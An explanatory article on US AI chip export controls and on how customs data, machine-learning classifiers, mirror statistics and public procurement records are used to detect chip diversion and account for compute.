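# Machine learning in AI chip export-control enforcement and compute accounting

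## AI chip export controls and the work of enforcing them

AI chip export controls are laws that require a government licence before processors used for large AI models can be exported to certain countries or buyers. The United States introduced the most important set in October 2022, aimed mainly at China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Other governments are involved because controlled chips usually reach forbidden buyers through a third country. This is known as diversion, which means moving a controlled item to a place or user that the licence or the rules do not allow.

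Servers ship as ordinary freight, so a dealer can lawfully buy one in one country and move it to another within days. Nothing in the sale alerts BIS, the agency that approved it. BIS has only the application, the exporter's certifications, and the buyer's statement of where the server will be and who will use it. These documents would not show that the buyer had lied or resold the server. Enforcement officials therefore have to find out where the chips went and, increasingly, what people do with them there.

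### AI chips and why governments control them

An AI chip, such as the H100 or B200 from the American company Nvidia, is a processor built for training or running large AI models. Training, the stage at which a model learns from data, takes so much computation that developers connect thousands of chips in a data centre to work as a single machine.

Two units recur in the rules and in the research on them. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of these operations in its training run. Total processing performance, or TPP, is the US rules' measure of a chip's speed. It equals the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on (how many binary digits each number takes up). TPP is a fixed property of a chip, but training compute measures work done,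 so it can't be read off a specification sheet.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls AI chips "SI" semiconductors, short for Super Intelligence, because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why chips are a good point of control, unlike data, algorithms and trained models, which people can copy and send anywhere at almost no cost. Large clusters are detectable because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable because a seller can withhold a physical object, and quantifiable because anyone with the records can count them and add up their rated speed. Finally, a small number of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the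 supply of the most advanced lithography machines, so a rule that binds a few companies covers most of the supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned similarly in its January 2025 *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It noted that leading developers had increased the computing power behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade, and concluded that whoever controls the chips for large clusters can regulate the spread of advanced models.

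This argument is stronger for large clusters than for small shipments. A site with tens of thousands of chips is hard to hide, but a smuggler can move servers a few at a time, and servers draw no power while they are being shipped. Counting chips also doesn't show what they are computing. Sastry and colleagues list diversion and evasion among the limits of their proposal. They also mention that better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, and that small specialised models could be dangerous while using little compute. Closer monitoring can also expose personal data and trade secrets.

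### How a US control works

A distributor that wants to sell servers with AI chips to a company in Southeast Asia starts by classifying the goods. Items on the US control list have an Export Control Classification Number; 3A090 covers advanced AI chips and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Classification depends mainly on performance, but also on whether the maker designs or markets the chip for data centres. Some machines fall under a different entry, such as one for encryption equipment, so the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added a paragraph to each of nine other entries to cover goods that reach the same performance.

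Licensing also depends on the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important for chips is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The chip rules name Macau separately and treat it the same way. The rules still apply after the first sale, so a reexport from one foreign country to another can need a licence, as can a transfer between two owners inside one country. The "foreign direct product" rule extends US controls to items that have never been in the United States, if the maker used certain US technology or software. This is how BIS can claim authority over a chip that is made in Taiwan and passes between two Asian dealers.

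Even when the destination alone does not require a licence, a sale may need one because of the end user or the end use. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties to whom exporters may not send specified goods without a licence. It also restricts exports for certain uses, such as work on supercomputers in countries of concern. End-use controls generally apply when the exporter has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which in export law includes having good reason to know. BIS therefore publishes "red flags", warning signs that should make a seller ask more questions, and it added five in the 2023 rule. In practice, sellers' own compliance staff are the first to enforce the controls.

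If the sale does need a licence, BIS and other departments review the application under a policy set out in the rules. That policy can be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review, which falls between the two and leaves officials the most discretion. Licence exceptions let specified sales go ahead without an ordinary licence.

### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

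The October 2022 controls required a licence to send advanced AI chips and computers containing them to China, and covered some of the equipment for making such chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave military modernisation and surveillance as its reasons. It put the rule into force quickly, arguing later that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. One commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rule. BIS disagreed, but simplified the chip entry in its October 2023 revision.

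That revision took effect on 17 November 2023. It changed the performance thresholds and extended the licence requirement to many more countries. It also introduced a test that has shaped enforcement ever since, requiring a licence to deliver these chips anywhere in the world to a company that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in a Group D:5 country or Macau. The 2022 rule had depended mostly on the destination of the shipment. After November 2023, exporters also had to know who owned the buyer, which shipping labels don't show.

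BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any destination, and officials would have weighed the country, the amount of computing power and the buyer's security. The rule was partly a response to Chinese companies buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without a licence requirement. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), it sorted countries into three tiers, with China in the most restricted. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, but it left the text in the regulations and only declined to enforce it.

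A second attempt to deal with ownership, the Affiliates Rule of 30 September 2025, extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed parties. BIS suspended the rule less than two months later, during trade negotiations with China. As of mid-2026, it was due to return on 10 November.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips, those with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. The change applies only to exports from the United States. A Chinese company's subsidiary abroad still faces a presumption of denial when it applies for H200s, even though the parent's application for the same chips in China gets case-by-case review.

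The conditions are a good example of how much rests on paper. An applicant must certify, among other things, that

- American customers will not wait longer for their own orders as a result;
- shipments of the product to China and Macau will stay at or below half of what US customers have received;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

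The applicant must also list remote users who are located in China or six other countries, or whose parent companies are. An independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before it leaves. This test is the only physical check among these conditions, and it shows what the chip can do but not where it goes. BIS has committed to routinely confirming relevant parts of the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate". It estimates that its standard application form takes 29.7 minutes to complete.

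In January 2025, the Diffusion Rule moved the headquarters test for the most advanced chips into a different section of the regulations as part of a new worldwide licence requirement. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, exporters had reason to wonder whether the older test still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on 31 May 2026, confirms that the 2023 test still applies, so a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence for these chips even in a country where other buyers need none. Data centre operators acting in good faith, and otherwise within the rules, could keep using and servicing the chips they already had until BIS gave further notice.

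On 19 November 2026, a further rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and added a licence requirement for five countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that give companies from Group D:5 countries or Macau remote use of more than 12 million TPP.

These changes make it hard to tell from a chip's location alone whether it is there legally. An H200 in a data centre in China may be contraband, or it may have arrived under a licence. The sale of a server found in Malaysia may have been lawful in one month and a violation in another, depending on the buyer's parent company. An investigator also needs to know the model, the date, the owner and sometimes the user.

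### Enforcement and compute accounting

Enforcing AI chip export controls involves determining whether particular chips went where they are not allowed and which people were involved. If a case ends in a penalty, the government must be able to prove what happened. Compute accounting involves estimating how many AI chips exist, who holds them, how much computation they have done and what it is for. These totals can be useful even with a wide margin of error.

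Enforcement and compute accounting help each other, up to a point. If a country is clearly using more chips than licences and lawful sales can explain, some were probably diverted, but the comparison doesn't show who smuggled them. Conversely, an inspector can find every licensed server where it should be and still not know whether a company in another country is training a model on it remotely. The rules now require both kinds of information. The cap on H200 sales to China depends on a count of units, and BIS relies first on the exporter for that count.

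### From data to action

Both jobs go through the same six steps: obtain data, flag something odd, identify those involved, confirm the facts, decide, act.

For the distributor in Southeast Asia, the data might be a customs declaration, which describes the servers by HS code, a number from the international Harmonized System. The US control list uses a different system, so the HS code alone does not show whether the servers need a licence. Other sources include company registers, public tenders and satellite images. Finding facts from material that anyone can lawfully obtain is called open-source investigation. For compute accounting, the most direct source is telemetry, the measurements a machine takes automatically as it runs, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. The operator normally holds these measurements and may not want to share them.

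A person or program then has to notice signs of a possible violation, such as a four-month-old buyer that has imported more servers than its building could power. The danger at this step is flagging cases that have an innocent explanation. A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases it wrongly flags. When lawful shipments far outnumber unlawful ones, even a low rate can produce so many false alarms that the real cases are hard to find.

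Identifying those involved requires entity resolution and ownership tracing. Entity resolution uses software to decide which records, under different names or addresses, refer to the same company or person. Investigators tracing ownership also face deliberate deception. The enforcement actions that Miller & Chevalier review involved front companies, false end-user statements and ownership structures meant to hide the real recipient.

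Once investigators have a lead, they need to establish the facts. The classic method is an end-use check, an official visit to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter declared and are being used as declared. Someone then decides what the facts show and whether to act on them. That judgement is partly legal and partly political, as the suspension of the Affiliates Rule during trade talks suggests. The last step is to act, which may mean refusing a licence, seizing goods, imposing a fine or bringing a criminal charge. This often requires another government's help when the goods or people are abroad.

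BIS has so far responded to its growing enforcement workload largely by hiring. It received an extra $44 million for enforcement in the 2026 fiscal year and began recruiting, mainly agents and overseas officers. For 2027 it has asked for a further $215 million, which would more than double the enforcement team. How much the staff can do depends on which of the six steps are already mostly automated data work and which still need an investigator, a lawyer or a diplomat.

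## Finding suspicious shipments in customs and trade records

The first two of the six steps from data to action look the best suited to a computer, because governments already collect millions of customs declarations and a program can read all of them. But customs services designed these records for collecting duty, and the declaration for an AI server going to a smuggler looks much the same as the declaration for one going to a hospital.

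### What a shipment record holds

Suppose an American company sells eight AI servers to a distributor in Southeast Asia. The company files an export declaration with the US government, the carrier issues a transport document (for sea freight, a bill of lading), and the distributor files an import declaration when the servers arrive. Together, these documents give the names and addresses of the parties, a short description of the goods, their Harmonized System (HS) code, the quantity, weight and value, and the route. For goods on the US control list, the export declaration should also give the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN).

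No single organisation has all the records. The US government has the export declaration and the distributor's government has the import declaration. If the distributor then sends the servers to China, US agencies have no record of that shipment unless another government or a data company supplies one. Data companies collect shipment records where they can and sell access to them. The United Nations publishes trade statistics in its UN Comtrade database, but these are totals by product, pair of countries and period, so nobody can pick out an individual shipment.

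HS codes, though the obvious field to search, are a poor way to find controlled goods. *Machine learning for detection of trade in strategic goods* (Nelson, 2020) explains that customs authorities use the HS to set tariffs, so it sorts goods by industry and then by increasingly narrow product type, whereas control lists sort goods by what they can do, often with a numerical threshold. A few controlled items, such as depleted uranium, have their own HS code, but most share a code with ordinary goods, and exporters may ship the same controlled item under several codes. Traders also choose the code themselves, with little checking, so some enter the wrong one by mistake and others do so deliberately.

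A controlled AI server and an uncontrolled one can share a customs code. HS heading 8471 covers automatic data-processing machines, including laptops, desktops and servers, and has no field for total processing performance (TPP). The European Commission publishes a table that links customs codes to its control list, and Nelson considers such tables useful guides. But they show which code a controlled item should have, and exporters often use a different one.

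A language model could read the description of the goods and propose a customs code. *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data* (2025), a preprint discussed below, mentions a trial of this with BERT, an older language model, and describes the result as superior without giving an accuracy rate. Accuracy would depend heavily on the number of digits required, since the international code has six and national versions add more. For AI chips, a model would be more useful if it found the product name in the description, looked up the chip's specifications and calculated its TPP, but this fails when the trader gives only a vague description such as "computer parts".

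### Comparing what two countries report

The oldest of the statistical methods compares one country's recorded exports to another with the second country's recorded imports from the first, and it requires no machine learning. The two figures should roughly match, so an analyst can investigate large gaps. Economists call the paired figures mirror statistics. Customs services have mostly used them to find importers who understate the value of their goods to pay less duty.

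If country A reports sending 10,000 servers to country B in a year and B reports receiving 7,000, the other 3,000 may have gone somewhere else. They may also have left A in December and reached B in January, or B's importers may have used a different HS code. Comparisons in dollars can also show a gap because exporters usually report the value at the port of departure, while many countries add freight and insurance to the value of imports. Records may also disagree when goods pass through a trading hub, since the exporter may name the hub as the destination while the final importer names the country where the goods were made.

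A second comparison, between the number of servers that should be in B and the data centres there, is closer to what export-control officials want to know. If B imported 7,000 servers and reported sending 1,000 abroad, 6,000 should remain. An analyst can check whether B's data centres have room for that many and use enough electricity to run them. If they have room for only 2,000, the other 4,000 are unaccounted for.

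These gaps leave a lot of room for interpretation, as recent arguments about tariffs show. Fortune (2026) reported a $112 billion difference between what China said it had shipped to the United States and what the United States said it had received, and took it as a sign of growing tariff evasion. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) collects five estimates of the goods that exporters send through third countries to avoid US tariffs, or of related trade. They range from about $40 billion to $303 billion a year and rest on different data and definitions. The White House accepts that some of the shift in trade since 2018 comes from companies that actually moved production. A method that leaves the total uncertain by a factor of seven can't identify which containers to inspect.

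A worse problem for chips is that mirror statistics reveal only disagreement between two sets of declarations. If a smuggler declares AI servers as ordinary computers when they leave B, and a partner in China declares them the same way on arrival, the records show no gap. The method is most useful for deciding which routes and months to examine more closely.

### Training a classifier on declared goods

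A program can learn to pick out individual shipments through supervised classification. People give it past examples labeled with the right answer, and it learns which combinations of fields go with which answer. Nelson, who had worked as an analyst at BIS and the International Atomic Energy Agency, proposed using exporters' own declarations as the labels. A shipment would count as controlled if the exporter had written an ECCN on the form, and as ordinary otherwise.

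An agency following this design builds a separate model for each controlled item. It starts by collecting every past export declared under that item's ECCN and counting the HS codes used. In Nelson's example, which uses made-up percentages, 45% of controlled shipments of maraging steel, a very strong alloy, go under one code, 17%, 15% and 11% go under three others, and the rest go under five rarer codes. Nelson suggests dropping any code that accounts for less than 10%, to keep out irrelevant trade. The agency then collects all shipments declared under the four remaining codes without an ECCN. The model uses quantity, weight, value, HS code and destination to tell the two groups apart.

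In the made-up example, that cut-off excludes 12% of the known controlled shipments, which were filed under the five discarded codes. A trader who deliberately picked an odd code would probably have used one of those five.

The next difficulty is that controlled goods are rare. In 2018, by Nelson's figures, exporters sent $44.6 billion of goods out of the United States under a licence, or 2.7% of exports by value. A lazy model could call everything ordinary and be right about 97% of the trade. Nelson therefore rebalances the data with a technique called SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling), which creates artificial examples of the rare group. It takes a real controlled shipment, finds a similar one, and places a new example somewhere between them:

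new example = first shipment + u × (second shipment − first shipment), where u is a random number between 0 and 1.

If one shipment has 8 servers worth $2.4 million, the other has 12 worth $3.8 million, and u is 0.5, the artificial shipment has 10 servers worth $3.1 million. Fields like destination need a modified version of this method, because there is no halfway point between Malaysia and Singapore. The agency should set aside its test data before it creates any artificial examples. Otherwise near-copies of the test shipments end up in the training data, which inflates the model's test score.

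The classifier is a Random Forest, a collection of hundreds or thousands of decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of simple tests, such as whether the value per item is above $100,000. Training selects each test to separate controlled from ordinary shipments as cleanly as possible. Each tree is trained on a random part of the records and a random selection of the fields, so the trees make different mistakes. The forest classifies a shipment as controlled if most of its trees do. The share of trees that do can also serve as a score for ranking shipments. The method also shows which fields mattered most, which helps an officer who has to justify an inspection.

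Nelson calls the 2020 article a "theoretical exercise" and never ran the design. The article reports no accuracy, false-alarm rate or test on customs data. The design is sensible, but the case for it depends on how well similar methods have worked on other problems, such as card fraud.

This model looks for controlled goods that exporters did not declare as controlled, so it would help against an exporter who ships AI servers from California under a false description. In many diversion schemes, though, the first export is lawful and correctly declared, so a model at the US border would not flag it. The customs service in the distributor's country could run a similar model on its own exports, but it would need examples labelled with ECCNs or an equivalent. No version of the model could apply the headquarters test from shipment records alone.

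### Looking for outliers without labels

Unsupervised methods don't need labels. They learn what is usual in the data and flag records that are far from it. The 2025 preprint tries this on trade in chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which governments control under the Montreal Protocol. It uses 100,000 real records from UN Comtrade for 2020 to 2022. The preprint calls these records shipments, but some list the trading partner as "World", so at least some of them, and probably all, are national totals.

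The preprint combines several simple detectors. One sorts the records into four groups by value and weight. Another computes each record's price per kilogram and compares it with others under the same HS code. It flags prices far outside the interquartile range, which spans the middle half of prices; the usual limit is one and a half times the width of the range beyond either end. A third searches the descriptions for vague words such as "mixtures". The preprint also uses an Isolation Forest to find exceptionally large trades. This method repeatedly splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate each record from the rest; unusual records take fewer. A weighted score then ranks the results.

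The price test flagged 1,351 records. Removing shipments under one kilogram, for which a rounding error can produce an absurd price, left 1,288 for customs officers to review. Nobody compared them with confirmed smuggling cases, so the share that were illegal is unknown.

The preprint's two other kinds of support are weak. It reports that vague descriptions and high value were the best predictors of risk, but "risk" here is the preprint's own score, so the finding mostly describes how the score works. It also treats "mixtures containing halogenated derivatives" as vague, although the phrase is close to the official wording of the HS category, so a trader who describes the goods correctly gets flagged.

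The other supporting evidence is a jump in very large trades in early 2021, which the preprint links to a US law on refrigerant gases passed in December 2020. If that explanation is right, the detector worked, but it found companies responding legally to a new rule. A similar detector would also flag legal trade in AI chips, where a new product, data centre or licensing deadline can produce a country's largest shipment to date.

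Price per kilogram could still be useful for chips. Suppose an ordinary server costs $8,000 and weighs 25 kilograms, or $320 per kilogram, while an AI server costs $300,000 and weighs 130 kilograms, or about $2,300 per kilogram. Someone who declares AI servers as ordinary ones must also lie about the value or the weight, or the price per kilogram will stand out. An outlier test is therefore a reasonable way to find AI servers hidden among other computers, but it can't show whether the buyer is allowed to have them.

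### Why most flags are wrong

Even a screen better than any in these studies would flag mostly innocent shipments when diversion is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 shipments are on their way to a forbidden buyer, and the screen flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. Officers would get 10,089 flags, of which 90, or fewer than one in a hundred, would be correct.

The cause is the rarity of the crime. In general, if a share p of shipments is diverted, the screen catches a share c of those and has a false-alarm rate f, then

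share of flags that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

When p is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is tiny too. Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. The screen above classifies 99.0% of all shipments correctly, and a screen that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% correctly.

If an analyst needs two hours for each flag, reviewing 10,089 flags would take about ten people a full year. There are several ways to reduce that workload, and some help much more than others.

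| What the agency does | Diverted shipments flagged | Innocent shipments flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the original screen | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Checks only the 500 highest-ranked flags, if 40 are real | 40 | 460 | 8% |
| Cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Adds an independent second source | 72 | 500 | 13% |
| Screens only 20,000 shipments that include all 100 | 90 | 199 | 31% |

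Ranking helps because officers rarely have time to check every flag. In the table, 500 flags picked at random would contain four or five real cases, while the 500 highest-ranked flags contain 40. Officers who check only those 500 would still miss the other 60 diverted shipments, including ten that the screen never flagged.

The second source in the table might be a check of company records that flags 80% of the diverted shipments and 5% of the innocent ones. Applied to the original flags, it keeps 72 of the 90 real cases and removes 95% of the false alarms. This result depends on the two sources making different mistakes. If the first screen flags buyers that are only a few months old, and the company check also treats young firms as suspicious, the same honest start-ups will fail both tests. If half of the false alarms survive the second check, about 5,000 remain and only 1.4% of the remaining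 flags are correct. A second source is more useful if it adds a different kind of information, such as a match from entity resolution showing that the buyer shares a telephone number with a known military supplier.

The last row makes the biggest difference. Most of the million shipments have nothing to do with AI chips, and an agency that could exclude them would have far fewer to check. But someone has to identify which shipments contain the chips. Because so few companies design AI chips, manufacturers' records of serial numbers and first buyers would be a better starting point than customs data.

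How many false alarms an agency can tolerate also depends on how it responds to a flag. Nelson suggests contacting flagged exporters to offer training on the licensing rules. A screen whose flags are wrong nine times out of ten may be worth having for that purpose, but not for deciding when to seize a cargo or send an agent abroad.

### Too few confirmed cases to learn from

The table assumes that all 100 diverted shipments are known, but agencies know only about the ones they caught. Because AI chips are a new product, agencies have caught few such shipments, and many of those belong to the same few schemes. A model trained on 30 shipments by one network may learn little more than that network's habits.

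The known cases are also unrepresentative. Investigators tend to catch people who were careless, whose partners informed on them, or who used a route that officials were already watching. A model trained on these cases will find more people like that. Diverted shipments that nobody noticed are labeled "innocent" in the training data, so the model learns to treat successful smuggling as normal. The test data has the same mislabeling, so if the model flags a diverted shipment that nobody investigated, the test counts it as a false alarm.

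Nelson's use of declared ECCNs as labels avoids the shortage because declared exports are plentiful, but these labels show only whether goods are controlled, not whether a shipment was diverted. In a footnote to a later summary, *Improving Strategic Trade Detection and Classification through Machine Learning*, Nelson (2021) concedes that the labels also depend on exporters having filled in the form correctly. The hope is that most exporters are honest, so the dishonest ones will look out of place.

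Using the model can make the bias worse. Officers inspect the shipments it flags, find some violations and add them to the training data, while the routes it doesn't flag produce no new examples. The standard remedy is to inspect some shipments at random. But if one shipment in 10,000 is diverted, a thousand random inspections would find only 0.1 cases on average. In the narrower pool of 20,000 shipments, a thousand inspections would find about five. An agency could just manage that many, and they would provide an unbiased estimate of how much diversion there is, which agencies currently lack.

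Smugglers also change their methods when the old ones stop working, so labels go out of date. A model trained on shipments through one country is of little use after smugglers move to another.

### What BIS has to work with

The most detailed public account of BIS's own technology dates from 2022, when the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, interviewed more than 50 people, including current and former officials. CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* describes analysts who worked mainly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel. The main trade database held tens of billions of records, but it crashed so often that running the same search twice could return different results. The Commerce Department's own data covered direct exports from the United States but not the reexports through which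 diversion happens. One interviewee estimated that enforcement officers spent 80% of their time looking for data and 20% analysing it.

CSIS proposed spending $25 million a year for five years on data, software and specialists. It predicted that relatively modest investments could make analysts 5 to 10 times more productive, but showed no calculation for that figure. Its interview evidence supports a smaller gain. Reversing the 80/20 split, so that analysts spend 80% of their time on analysis instead of 20%, would give them four times as many hours for it. A gain of 5 to 10 times would also require them to get more done in each hour. Accrete AI, an AI company, helped pay for the study, which is another reason to treat the prediction as aspirational.

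The same CSIS study also reported that analysts, even with poor tools, were already identifying more suspicious companies than the agents could inspect, and this finding has held up better. Better software would lengthen the list of companies awaiting inspection, so CSIS asked for another $18.4 million a year for 48 enforcement positions, plus $1.2 million for secure office space.

BIS's budget has grown unevenly since then. In early 2025 most of the agency's senior leaders took forced early retirement, according to Gibson Dunn's *Mixed messaging or mission pivot?* (2025), and staff heard that more cuts might follow. That July, a House committee proposed $303 million for fiscal 2026, an increase of $112 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). BIS received $235 million and has requested an increase to $450 million for 2027,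 according to a summary of the request on the legal news site Mondaq.

BIS head Kessler (2026) told a House committee in July, in *FY27 BIS Budget*, that the agency's budget request would raise enforcement spending from $122 million to $301 million and enforcement positions from 299 to 669. The number of enforcement officials abroad would rise from 25 to 65. The wider request includes 57 staff to work on leads and prosecutions, and 38 engineers and other technical experts who would help decide whether an item needs a licence. According to Roll Call (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told another House committee in April that new agents would pay for themselves through fines.

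Kessler told the committee that enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle". As an agency head asking for money, he had good reason to say this, but CSIS heard the same thing from its interviewees in 2022, when the agency was smaller and the chip rules were new. If this is true, a screening tool that ranked existing leads better might help BIS a lot, while one that produced another 10,000 flags would not help.

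Much less is public about the software. Kessler's testimony doesn't mention a new data system. A bill in the 2025–26 Congress, H.R. 4920, would direct BIS to replace its main computer systems and buy commercial data and tools for combining it, with work continuing to 2030 if Congress provides the money. According to the summary on CongressDocket, the new system would combine case management with the analysis of outside trade data. CSIS had recommended much of this, and the bill's sponsors evidently thought in 2025 or 2026 that it still needed to be done. These sources don't establish whether BIS analysts still depend on Google and Excel in late 2026 or whether bigger budgets have already given them something better.

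### The "detective border" and customs agencies elsewhere

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which polices goods entering and leaving the country, has more data than BIS and more experience with automated screening. In August 2026 the White House announced that CBP would get an AI-enabled "detective border" to catch importers who disguise Chinese goods as products of other countries. It would combine several of the methods described above on one platform. Programs would look for unusual routes, compare the two countries' trade figures, trace links between companies, and check whether a factory could have made what it claims to export. Image-recognition software would compare X-rays of containers with the declared contents.

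In its announcement, the White House says that CBP already uses AI to choose shipments for inspection, detect anomalies and help scan containers. But it calls the combined platform "emerging" and lists much of what the platform "should" do. The Bloomberg report *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (Curtis, 2026) and the law firm Cooley's *White House Steps Up Trade Fraud Enforcement With AI* both describe the platform as under development.

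In the 526 days after the January 2025 inauguration, CBP found discrepancies in 323,677 shipments after releasing them, up from 93,744 in the 526 days before. The related revenue assessments rose from $9.6 billion to $25.8 billion. The White House attributes the increase to CBP's use of its existing powers and doesn't credit the new platform. Tariffs also rose sharply in the same period, which gave importers more duties to evade and more rules to get wrong. These figures, the only ones available, therefore don't measure how well AI screening works. The White House says it is too early to judge the overall effect of its policies.

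The companies that sell this kind of software are less cautious. Exiger's *White House Transshipment Report* (2026) tells importers that CBP "has deployed" the detective border, and recommends Exiger's product for finding violators. Exiger also supplied the $75 billion estimate of illegal transshipment that the White House uses as its central case. The estimate may be sound, but Exiger earns more if governments and importers believe that the problem is large and that software can solve it.

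Even a finished system for detecting suspicious shipments at the U.S. border would only partly address chip diversion, because tariff evaders bring goods into the country while chip diverters send them elsewhere. When goods enter the United States, CBP can hold the container and question the importer, and it mainly needs to determine where the goods were made. For a diverted server, the manufacturer is known, and officials need to find out where it went and who is using it. If the server travels from Malaysia to China, it crosses no U.S. border on that trip, so American officers can't inspect it.

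Some of the tools would carry over to AI chip exports. Checking whether a factory could have produced its exports is much like checking whether a buyer's building could power its servers, and links between companies matter in both kinds of case. An executive order of June 2026 requires importers to disclose more about their owners and affiliates, but it covers only companies that import into the United States. The same information about foreign buyers of AI chips would be more valuable to BIS than a better algorithm.

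The customs services of the countries between Malaysia and China hold the best records of that journey, but few of those services had advanced screening when the World Customs Organization (WCO), their intergovernmental body, surveyed them in 2024. In *Results of the WCO Smart Customs Survey*, WCO (2024) counted 12 of 116 administrations with AI or machine learning fully in use, 43 developing or piloting it, and 45 considering it. They most often reported needing technical skills. Adoption has probably risen since, although the 70 members that did not reply may well have been behind those that did.

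The WCO's *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Customs* (2025), a guide written by a consultant, warns of a growing divide between administrations that can use these tools and those that lack the staff or equipment. A Chinese customs fund financed the project, according to the WCO's *Smart Customs Project releases a detailed Report on the Adoption of AI/ML* (2025). The guide advises customs services to keep an officer responsible for each decision, partly because the output of complex models is hard to explain in a way that would satisfy a court. It also notes that the most powerful methods usually need large amounts of labelled data. A transit country that has never prosecuted a chip smuggler has no such data, and it may see little reason to collect any, since the law being broken is American and the trade brings in business.

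## Tracing smuggled chips through public records

Journalists and researchers have supplied much of the public evidence that smugglers take AI chips into China, even though they can't demand a company's shipping papers or search its warehouse. Sending a controlled chip to China without a licence breaks US law, but selling the same chip inside China is legal, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a smuggling estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. Chinese buyers therefore often describe their purchases openly, which helps investigators a great deal. A university may publish a tender that asks for an Nvidia chip by name, and later name the company that won the contract. Investigators then have to work out how that company got the chip.

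### Where outsiders look

The largest searches have used Chinese procurement notices. In 2024 C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, reviewed more than 100,000 of them for the New York Times and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips, some of which were on the US Entity List.

Finding a contract for restricted chips is often easier than working out what it shows. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) counts at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. In one of its four examples, a state-owned institute bought four A100s, an older Nvidia AI chip, for a communications platform. C4ADS checked corporate records and found that the supplier belonged to a state-linked technology group and was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.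 The other three examples are weaker. One is a tender with no winner yet, one covers networking equipment, storage and a Huawei server, and one is for a facial recognition server with no chip model given. Even the A100s may have entered China legally, because Nvidia could sell them there until October 2022 and Chinese companies had time to build up stocks.

The same problem affects a much larger study of purchases by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records for WireScreen, which sells corporate data. Buyers named a specific chip model in more than 540 of the records, according to the study's press announcement, *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (WireScreen, 2026). The announcement's title overstates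 the evidence. The Wire China, a news magazine, describes the records as requests and notes that they don't establish whether controlled chips ever reached the military. The records also start in 2019, more than three years before the chip controls, so some of the requests may have been for chips that needed no licence at the time.

Investigators also have to check each chip model against the control thresholds. When C4ADS (2026) studied data centres in Xinjiang, in western China, it found that the chips specified for vocational schools there were too slow to need an export licence.

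Commercial shipping data can show part of the route smuggled chips take. In 2024, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted chips, and that also sent similar hardware to Beijing. By September 2026, C4ADS (2026) had identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The research group All Eyes on Wagner (2025) found six shipments of A100s and H100s worth $642,060. The sums are small partly because this method finds a shipment only if the chip is named in the paperwork.

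National trade totals suggest smuggling on a much larger scale. In September 2026, an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compared Malaysian and Chinese records of trade between the two countries, a method known as mirror statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch calls the gap "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggling, though lawful trade through Singapore or Hong Kong could explain part of it. Still, mirror statistics can catch this kind of smuggling because a Chinese importer has less reason than a Malaysian exporter to lie about the goods.

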